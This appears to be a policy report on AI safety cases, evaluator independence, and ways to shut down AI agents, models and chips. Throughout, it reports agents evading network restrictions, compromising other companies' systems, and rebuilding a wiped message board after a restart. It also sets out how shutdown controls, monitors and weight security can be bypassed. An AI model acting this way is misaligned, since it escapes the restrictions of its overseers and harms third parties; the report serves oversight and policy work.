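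Authorities should closely examine any claim that relies on multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. Suppose an agent has passed 300 trials without breaking a rule, and a separate monitor has caught all 300 planted violations. Each could still fail 1% of the time, and a developer might multiply these rates to claim that both will fail together at most once in 10,000 tasks. That is valid only if they fail independently, and an agent and a monitor built on the same model may well have the same blind spots. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a result from 2020 that does not assume independence. In this example, it gives a limit of 3/600, or one in 200, which is no better than the limit from 600 clean trials of the whole system.

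Evidence about one component can also be mistaken for evidence about the whole system. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected the text to make clear that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system and not the full system. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but a reader of the first version could easily have relied on a test that nobody had done. For each claim, an authority should ask which component the testers examined, which version of it, and what was connected to it at the time.

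A safety case should also list the conditions that would invalidate it. The hospital's case depends on the agent having only one way to cancel appointments. If someone later lets the agent send email, it could ask a clerk to cancel hundreds of appointments from the clerk's own account, and the limit of 20 an hour would not prevent this.

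## Who does the checking and how independent they are

A developer can write a safety case without outside help, so before relying on it, an authority needs to know who else examined the evidence, what they could see and who paid them. The table compares the four kinds of checker.

| | Developer's own staff | Evaluators the developer invites | State-certified private verifiers | Government institutes |
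|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything | Whatever the agreement grants | Depends on the law; California's grants none | By agreement in Britain and the US, by law in the EU |
| Expertise | Best on their own model | High, but in few organisations | Unproven; California has yet to certify any | High where the institute can compete for staff |
| Speed | Can start during training | Days before a release, or continuous if they work on site | Yearly or half-yearly under the main proposals | Often days before a release |
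| Who pays | Developer | Often the developer, sometimes only with free use of its models | Usually the developer | Taxpayers |
| Main conflict of interest | Wants to release the model | Wants the developer to invite it back | Wants the developer to hire it again | Answers to politicians and may need developers' goodwill |

Developers can run checks that nobody else can. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. But Anthropic searched only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. An authority that relies on a developer's own tests also relies on the developer to decide when to check.

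### What a checker can see

| Access | What the checker can find out | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | What a customer can get from it today | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | What someone who got round the protections could do | How well the protections work |
| Weights | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities, and whether the model's internal activity suggests it recognised a test | What happened during development |
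| Internal records and staff | Whether the company's claims match its logs, and how it handled earlier warnings | Anything nobody recorded or is willing to mention |

GAO's investigators had access only to the public chatbots, while AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. A checker with both versions of a model can measure the safeguards' effect by running the same tasks on each. If a model completes 60% of attack tasks without safeguards and 3% with them, the safeguards stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

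Even with the finished model's weights, an evaluator can learn little about how the company built and used it. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

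Apollo Research has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but the timing of the incident supports its case. Access alone would still not have been enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's own engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, and an outsider working alongside them could have made the same mistake.

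A checker also has to be able to search all the records. Suppose each of Anthropic's four incidents appeared in just one of the 141,000 transcripts. A checker who read 1,000 of them at random would have had a chance of

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,000)^4 ≈ 2.8%

of seeing even one incident. A 95% chance would have required reading about 74,000 transcripts. For rare events, an authority should therefore ask whether the checker could run its own searches on the full set, since a random sample would probably have looked clean.

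### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and share their evidence and conclusions.

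According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and a place to work in its offices, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Some power to redact is reasonable, since a published description of a flaw could help an attacker. But readers can't tell whether a redaction removed dangerous details or something that would embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic's proposal for a law, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have evaluators comment publicly on whether the developer's redactions to its risk report were appropriate. METR could do the same for redactions to its own findings.

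OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The arrangement can satisfy the accord and still fall short of Altman's pledge, because the accord asks for less. An authority should check in the signed agreements which systems and records are covered and for how long.

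Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. Employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, and evaluators won't know what they missed. Agreements with evaluators should therefore list what staff may discuss without permission and allow interviews without a manager present. An authority could also require companies to report any disciplinary action that involves contact with an evaluator.

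### California's certified verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, that create a profession of AI auditors in California. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates for their demonstrated expertise in assessing risk. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing these organisations, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

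AB 1405 covers the wider group of auditors who check whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must join a public registry, and anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final summary doesn't include that ban. The bill also protects auditors' employees who blow the whistle.

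Newsom's order of September 18, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, brings some of the deadlines forward:

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and application procedures for verification organisations | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Setting up the auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | Initial requirements by December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on audits by unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | No change |

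SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, and it doesn't give verifiers a right to see anything. A developer's main reason to hire one may be that an audit counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm.

The order also asked for advice on two stronger measures. One would require every large frontier developer to place a designated verifier inside its laboratories for periodic audits. The other would require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already produce. In November, the recommendations described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) called for mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The legislature would have to change the law to make this testing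 mandatory.

California lawmakers have repeatedly proposed compulsory audits and then dropped them, including from an earlier version of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a possible reason, a letter from industry groups that described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent" and lacking standards. The objection was fair, but few people will train as auditors if nobody has to hire them. SB 813 sensibly starts by deciding who qualifies as an auditor, though developers can ignore the result until another law makes audits compulsory.

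Other legislators have gone further. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill that requires annual audits of large developers and gives auditors access to all material they reasonably need. A draft federal bill would require audits twice a year by licensed verifiers, with access to unredacted documents and to staff. TechNet, an industry group, objects that developers may face conflicting standards in different states. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere.

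Some evaluators already have their own standards. SecureBio, which assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for biological risks before its release, follows principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. California could adopt parts of such standards, but it should hesitate to let evaluators write all the rules it will judge them by.

### When the company under test pays

The usual objection to private verifiers is that a company can choose a lenient one and drop a strict one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has heard this worry from evaluators. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), she quotes them as saying "we want them to let us back in" and asks what evaluators leave out to keep their access.

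SB 813 lets the company under test pay its verifier a market rate but forbids any payment that depends on the findings. The company therefore can't pay directly for a favorable report, but the verifier could still lose its next contract over a harsh one. Suppose a yearly contract is worth $2 million and an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing it from 10% to 50%. That report would cost the verifier $800,000 on average.

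The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, recommends that evaluators should control what they publish and have no other significant business with the developer. It also recommends that developers should bring in several organisations and let them disclose where they disagree. Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a large consultancy, as an evaluator, so an authority applying this standard would want to know what other work Accenture does for Anthropic.

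In its proposed law, Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from public or pooled funds. This would remove most of the financial pressure to be lenient if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator. If the developer still chose, an evaluator that wanted more work would face the same pressure.

A developer can also influence a check by paying for the tools used in it. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models. A developer that supplies such credits can limit how far an inquiry goes, even though the credits are not a fee. METR also used a model from the same family as the agents that took part in the attack, and a related model may overlook the same things. METR or an authority could test for this by having people, or another developer's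 model, reread part of the evidence.

The shortage of experts makes complete separation difficult. Singer, Bateman and colleagues disclose that since they finished work on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. Banning all such moves would shrink an already small pool of experts, but a waiting period, which AB 1405 lacks, would be a modest burden.

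### The American centre and the White House

A government institute doesn't need developers' fees, but it can come under political pressure. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new AI models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its access to models depends on voluntary agreements. These began under President Biden, when leading companies promised to share details of their models and follow guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

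The Associated Press reported on the centre in November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

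Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The evidence for the new reporting line is weaker than for the rest, because it comes from two unnamed people. But the halt in publication is a problem whether or not the reporting line has changed, because outsiders can't tell if findings have been softened when they never see them.

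The White House has also developed a separate, confidential process. An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. By August 5, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers were criticising its approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In September, advocates asked the president to publish the framework, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

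The White House has good reason to keep test questions secret, but it could safely disclose which companies take part, what triggers a review and what happens after a bad result. Without those facts, the health authority in the hospital example couldn't tell whether anyone in Washington had reviewed the model behind its scheduling agent.

### London and Brussels

| Institute | Resources | Power over developers | What it makes public |
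|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year | None of its own; companies cooperate voluntarily | Nothing recently |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £80 million a year | None of its own; companies cooperate voluntarily | Detailed results of some tests |
| AI Office (EU) | 36 people in its evaluation unit, plus a panel of 60 outside experts | Can demand information, test models and propose fines | Guidance; companies' documentation stays confidential |

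The resource figures measure different things, so they don't allow an exact ranking of the three institutes, but the two budgets are easier to compare. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which would make the British budget around $80 million. The head of MI6 cited a somewhat higher figure, £80 million. CAISSI is very small by either comparison. Its whole annual budget would cover 25 bills for credits like the one in METR's investigation.

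In Britain, AISI has the money to build demanding tests with outside specialists, but a developer that refuses it access breaks no law. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company that withholds information, but its evaluation unit is small for the number of models it may have to examine. According to Stan, the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June. They can advise and raise alerts, but they don't replace full-time staff who can run a long test.

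Money alone wouldn't solve CAISSI's problems, and the EU needs enough engineers as well as legal powers. For a country starting from nothing, it seems better to establish the power to require access first, if it can borrow testers from elsewhere. Without that power, even a country with good testers can assess only the models that companies choose to show it.

Private verification would not remove the need for a public institute. California's Government Operations Agency reported that just running an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is as much as CAISSI's entire budget at the upper end. Under the draft federal bill, a federal centre with CAISSI's former name would also license verifiers and review their audits. The centre would need more staff and stable leadership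 before its licences meant much.

### Signs of an inadequate check

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators inside a laboratory may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Suppose the company that supplies the hospital's scheduling agent gives the health authority a favourable report from an outside checker. The authority should be wary if:

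- The report leaves out the model version, the tools it had or whether the safeguards were on. The checker may have tested something quite different from the hospital's agent.
- The developer selected the logs, or the checker couldn't search the rest.
- The checker ran out of time or credits, and the report presents the unfinished tests as clean results.
- The report gives no uncertainties or possible errors. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, asks evaluators to disclose these while withholding details that would enable misuse.
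- The developer could delay or remove a conclusion, or the report has redactions that nobody explains.
- The checker has never publicly disagreed with a client, or depends on one client for most of its income.
- Nobody can name a decision that the developer changed after a check. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this number more revealing than a count of stopped projects, because a good challenge can change a plan before anyone needs to stop it. They also point out that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

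## How an AI system is switched off

At most AI companies, only people inside the company can stop a system, and they can often stop only part of it. An AI agent needs a model, a program that carries out the model's requests, and machines that may belong to several firms. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server its program runs on, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. Interrupting the agent at any one of these places leaves something running elsewhere.

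The program that carries out a model's requests is often the best place to start a shutdown. A model told to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Perez points out that this program is conventional software, so closing its account stops the emails whatever the model writes. Shutdown therefore doesn't have to depend on the model cooperating, as long as the agent can't alter or bypass the control.

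### From one agent to the weights

The table lists the main shutdown actions, from narrowest to broadest. The speeds are rough estimates, which an authority should replace with times measured in a drill.

| Act | Who can do it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one agent's session and cancel its credentials | Deployer | Seconds to an hour | Other agents, and tasks the agent has handed to other software |
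| Block a user or region | Developer or cloud company | Minutes | Everyone else's agents, and users who return through another account or country |
| Slow the service | Deployer, developer or cloud company | Minutes | Everything, at a lower rate |
| Disable the model everywhere the developer serves it | Developer | Minutes to hours | Resellers' and customers' copies, and agents' programs |
| Have cloud resellers do the same | Each reseller | Hours, depending on contracts | Copies on customers' own machines |
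| Stop the machines | Data-centre operator or electricity supplier | Minutes | Copies elsewhere |
| Secure or delete the weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Hours to secure known copies | Copies nobody knows about |

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent's program use an account. Cancelling them may not stop the agent at once, because many services check a credential only when they issue a temporary pass. An agent with a pass valid for an hour can keep working for up to an hour. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also distinguishes ending an agent's active session from permanently removing its identity and permissions. If the hospital only ends the session, other systems may still trust the agent's identity, and an attacker could use it later. The hospital should end the scheduling agent's session immediately and remove its identity once the emergency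 is over.

An agent may also have started other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which cancelling an agent's authority also cancels every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. This wouldn't stop a sub-agent that had logged in with a clerk's password.

Blocking only some users requires knowing who they are. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. Disabling a model doesn't stop the programs that used it, and some of them switch to another model automatically.

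Stopping the machines also cuts off other customers, and Perez warns that a power cut can destroy the logs investigators need. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers shutting down whole networks or power grids in the most extreme cases, and accepts that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. Only a danger on the same scale could justify such a shutdown.

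Whoever secures the weights should normally keep a copy as evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers to preserve the weights and usage records when an official orders a stop. Nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of the weights has been deleted. Barnett explains that ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves more as it runs. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by measuring signals that leak from the hardware.

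### Actions already in motion

Suppose the hospital's agent queues 600 cancellation messages for seven in the morning, and a nurse blocks its account at three. The messaging service will still send all 600 unless someone empties the queue. Payments, orders and database changes raise the same problem, and Perez finds that interrupting the system at any of the six places does not undo them. A shutdown plan therefore needs to list the outside services that may hold unfinished instructions and a person to call at each.

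It is easier to delay when an action becomes final. Perez suggests holding transfers before settlement and some messages before release, and keeping deleted files recoverable. A delay would suit a large refund but not an urgent message to a surgeon. Essential records also need a copy that the agent can't reach, and the hospital should practise restoring from it.

### 450,000 actions in 45 minutes

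Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents that each take five actions a minute, or 10,000 in total, and a faulty update makes all of them misbehave at once. Staff need 10 minutes to notice, 30 to decide what to do and 5 to do it.

| Delay | Minutes | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 10 | 100,000 |
| Deciding to stop | 30 | 300,000 |
| Carrying out the stop | 5 | 50,000 |
| Total | 45 | 450,000 |

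Two-thirds of the actions happen while people are deciding. Halving that delay would prevent 150,000 actions, three times as many as an instant switch would. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA says its monitoring hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds when it tries to leave its boundary. In this example, that hardware would prevent at most 50,000 actions unless it also acted without waiting for the decision.

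A company can decide faster by agreeing in advance on a mild measure that staff can take without permission. If the person who notices the fault slows every agent to one action a minute right away, the agents take 100,000 actions before detection and 70,000 in the next 35 minutes, or 170,000 in all. Holding each payment for an hour would also help, because staff would have 15 minutes after the shutdown to cancel even the earliest one.

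Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a system is working to defeat the response, Gruetzemacher prefers planned steps of increasing severity, each authorised by a person. Staff may not know at first which kind of incident they face, so an automatic pause is a sensible first step in either case if it is easy to reverse.

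Automatic pauses also delay ordinary actions when the alarm is false. Suppose only one alarm in 20 is real, and each false alarm pauses all 2,000 agents for 10 minutes. The 19 false alarms delay 1.9 million ordinary actions, and the real one prevents the 300,000 bad actions that would have happened while people decided whether to pause the agents. The breaker is worth having if a bad action does more than about six times as much harm as a delayed one. That is probably true of payments, but probably not of appointment reminders.

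The fault may also spread gradually. If it starts in one agent and the number of faulty agents doubles every four minutes, they take about 69,000 actions in 45 minutes. Cutting five minutes from any of the three delays would reduce the total to about 30,000.

Detection becomes the largest delay when a fault is hard to see. Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate that about two months passed between the first signs of OpenAI's incident and a full understanding of it. A system taking 10,000 actions a minute would take 864 million in 60 days, and the speed of the switch would hardly matter. Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents attacked, stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim can often protect itself quickly, but stopping the agents requires knowing where they are running.

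### Checking that the switch works

An authority cannot learn from developers' published safety frameworks whether the developers can stop a running system. Perez read the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found promises to delay development or withhold a release, but nothing about halting a model already in use. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a physical or agentic system could in principle have been stopped but wasn't, the technical means to stop it were usually missing. The incidents come from a public database and half date from 2024 or earlier, so the findings apply only roughly to today's agents.

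Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to name someone who can stop a system without asking permission, and to say when that arrangement took effect. They also want the company to have used the stop, or tested it under independent observation, or to admit that it has done neither. Because a company can easily supply a name, an authority can check the arrangement by calling the person at night and asking what they would do first.

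**A map of every place the model runs** should cover the developer's servers, resellers, licensed copies, internal systems and backups, and give a contact and a stopping method for each. Deployers need a similar list of their agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving every agent an owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but a seller of control tools commissioned it, so the figure is only a rough guide.

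An authority can estimate how many deployments a map leaves out by having two teams search separately, for example one through cloud bills and the other through network traffic. Suppose one team finds 40 deployments, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%, so its 40 are probably about 80% of the total. That suggests 50 deployments, of which the teams together found 46. The estimate will be too low if both teams miss the same kind of deployment, such as laptops that never connect to the company's network.

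**Timed drills.** A useful drill starts with a planted fault that staff don't know about, so that it also measures how long they take to notice the fault and decide what to do. The clock should stop when the last action reaches an outside service, because queued work may continue after a control panel shows "disabled". Microsoft's internal standard for its AI products, which Perez describes, calls for teams to document how long a rollback or switched-off feature takes to reach every endpoint. Testers can start with a separate copy of the system and then use a small share of real traffic.

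A few successful drills don't prove much, since a system that passes ten in a row could still have a failure rate of about one in four. The authority should ask for the slowest shutdown time as well as the average. It should also ask for drills at night, during a network failure and when the named person is on holiday.

**Fallback plans.** A shutdown that leaves an emergency ward without a schedule may do more harm than the fault that prompted it. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service while their AI is off. Existing continuity rules don't require them to be able to work without it.

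If the scheduling agent makes 500 bookings a day and a clerk can make 40 by telephone, the hospital would need 13 clerks to replace it completely. If only a fifth of the bookings are urgent, three clerks could handle those. The hospital also needs a recent copy of the schedule on paper or on a separate computer. Buying a second scheduling agent won't help if it uses the same model. Authorities also need a fallback, since an office that uses an AI system to manage emergencies may have to order that system stopped.

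**A tested restart.** Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an incident from removing its cause, and warns that lifting containment too early recreates the original danger. For example, Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after its incident, OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days after evaluations restarted.

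Before a restart, staff should save the logs, clear unfinished instructions and test the repaired system on the case that caused the fault. They can then bring it back in stages. If the company with 2,000 agents restarts only 20 and the fault is still there, those 20 will take 4,500 actions in the next 45 minutes, compared with 450,000 if all 2,000 were running. Someone should decide in advance who may approve each stage, because the laws Perez surveyed don't cover this.

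### Controls in chips and data centres

Some researchers want to build a shutdown mechanism into the chips. In one proposal Perez describes, a security module lets a chip work only while it has a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. An authority could then stop machines by refusing to renew the key, even without the owner's cooperation.

Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but leave less time to fix a breakdown at the licensing office. With 30-day licences that expire on different dates, withholding keys would take 15 days to stop half the chips and 30 to stop them all. Hourly licences would stop them all within an hour, but a breakdown lasting longer than that would also stop every hospital system on those chips. Someone would still have to decide when to withhold a key and on what evidence.

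Other proposals would help authorities find chips doing unreported work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes sending a cryptographic challenge, a small computing problem, to randomly chosen chips in a large data centre. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects customers' privacy. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

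Random checks are much more likely to find a secret training run than a running copy of a model. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and any chip doing unreported work fails the challenge. If a secret training run uses 10,000 of them, 29 challenges give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a forbidden model runs on eight chips, the auditor needs about 31,000 challenges for the same chance.

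Barnett wants governments to require new chips to prove their location in order to function, and to fund research on monitoring what chips are doing. Several problems remain:

- Monitors have to tell training from ordinary use without exposing customers' work, and withstand attacks by governments. Barnett says that the technology needs to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.
- New rules don't add controls to chips that companies have already bought. Smuggled chips may leave no records, and governments may refuse inspections of military sites.
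- A secret way to make chips stop would be valuable to an enemy, who could use it against a whole country's data centres at once.

Barnett suggests that rival governments that don't trust the monitors could, as a last resort, disconnect their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. This is easier to verify, but the governments lose all the useful work the chips were doing.

### Copies out of reach

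An authority can ask download sites to remove an open-weight model and ask companies to stop using it. Perez found no AI law that covers the sites distributing models. Removal also prevents only new downloads. If 5,000 organisations have a copy and 95% agree to delete it, 250 copies remain, probably including those held by the people the authority was most worried about.

Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. On AISI's simulated company network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. If that gap is typical, an authority that finds a dangerous ability in a new closed model may have only about half a year before an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, has it too.

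A company can turn off its own copy of a model in minutes, but even a cooperative company will be reluctant to do so if it would need years to replace what the copy does. Authorities should ask critical services how long a replacement would take, wherever the model comes from.

Stolen copies are harder to find because the thief hides them. One terabyte of weights takes about two hours and 13 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to a thousandth of that speed, copying takes about 93 days, so guards have a realistic chance of noticing. Compressing the weights would shorten the copying time. Barnett notes that monitoring a developer after it has trained a dangerous model may be too late, since someone may already have taken a copy. If the thief shares it with only a small group, authorities might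 be able to stop it spreading further, but they couldn't verify that they had succeeded.

When a system runs abroad, an authority can act on local resellers and customers, block network access or ask the foreign government for help. China's rules on generative AI provide for technical measures against services from outside the mainland. Blocks slow ordinary users down, but people can get round them, and the system keeps running elsewhere.

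Voluntary cooperation across borders can work for a while. Perez gives the example of antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers working together to contain the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in 2008. One participant said the group couldn't force members to do anything, because they would quit. An authority should agree with foreign hosts in advance on whom to call and what evidence the hosts need.

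### Are governments losing the ability to restrain AI?

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that the problem of copies will get worse until governments can no longer restrain AI even if they want to. Governments can still find the large sites where training happens, but once a developer has trained a dangerous model, they have to restrict every small group of chips that could run it. Meanwhile, chips are spreading to more countries, developers are learning to train models across separate sites, and better methods are reducing the computing power needed for training.

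Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose control. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, such as the release of a dangerous model, six as difficult to reverse, and four as reversible, such as a country's refusal to accept inspections. Because nobody can say in advance which step will be the last, Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and starting talks between the United States and China now, while these measures are fairly cheap.

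How long governments have to act depends heavily on how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls, and nobody knows that rate well. Barnett cites estimates that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, and a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training the model would occupy about 8,000 chips for a year. If the requirement falls threefold each year, then in about eight years a single chip could do the job within a year. If it falls sixtyfold, that would be possible in little more than two years. A government could build a system of chip inspections in eight years, but probably not in two.

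These dates hold only if progress continues at a steady rate and one chip has enough memory, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. They still support Barnett's claim that compute rules will weaken, and they show why a government shouldn't plan on having a particular number of years.

The argument is strongest for models that one person could use to cause a catastrophe, because a single hidden copy would be enough. It is weaker for more ordinary dangers, because serving millions of users or running huge numbers of agents still takes large data centres, which authorities can find. Shutting those down would prevent most of the harm even if some copies survived. Barnett accepts that the proposed measures are less useful to governments willing to settle for less certainty. The June withdrawal also showed that a government could still get two leading closed models taken offline worldwide.

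Barnett's advice to act early needs some limit, because if no one can see the last safe moment, the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time. One limit is to prefer measures that can be reversed. A government can abandon a chip register that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't recall model weights after their release, which favours starting with the register. Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services. That has a more serious drawback, because it would give a few companies the power to switch off everyone else's computing.

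International restraint is the least certain part of the plan. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than AI models, which can be copied onto a hard drive. An agreement on AI would therefore have to focus on chips and data centres, and would become less reliable as dangerous models needed fewer of them.

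### Who else could use the switch

A shutdown control is a target for attackers. Anyone who can stop a hospital's systems, for example, can hold the hospital to ransom. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez also describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative powers to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent would have passed a simple test of whether it accepts interruption.

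A shutdown control has to check who is giving the order and whether they have the authority to do so. The check should run outside the agent, so that the agent can't be fooled or interfere. Requiring two of three keyholders to approve a long shutdown can be both safer and more dependable than relying on one. Suppose each keyholder has a 1% chance of losing the key to an attacker and a 90% chance of being reachable within five minutes. An attacker would get two keys about 0.03% of the time, and at least two keyholders would be reachable about 97% of the time. These figures assume that the keyholders' risks are independent, so they shouldn't share an office or a password manager. Any one keyholder could still order a short pause.

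Whoever can switch off an AI system can also use that power to pressure customers. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon argued in court that it couldn't rely on a company that might "pull the plug at any time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic replied that it cannot control its models after a certain point.

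On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It also found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision and was considering all options, including further review.

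A federal judge in California had ruled during the summer that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The California and Washington rulings concern separate designations. In its brief to the Washington court, Anthropic (2026) identified the law at issue as section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, while the California case involved section 3252 of title 10.

The Washington ruling concerns what the government may refuse to buy. It doesn't make shutdown controls unlawful, but it gives developers a commercial reason to weaken them. If important customers see a developer's influence over its model as a risk, the developer may offer them copies it can't access, which are the hardest for regulators to stop. Open-weight models appeal to some buyers because no foreign company can turn them off.

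Sharing control would reduce the conflict. A customer with a critical service could have a switch for its own copy of the model, while the developer kept the ability to disable the model elsewhere. If the developer also keeps a switch over the customer's copy, the contract could limit its use to stated emergencies, require notice whenever there is time, and name the person to call. For the hospital, this should be someone who can be reached at any hour and can start the telephone bookings.

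## Incident reports and the speed of response

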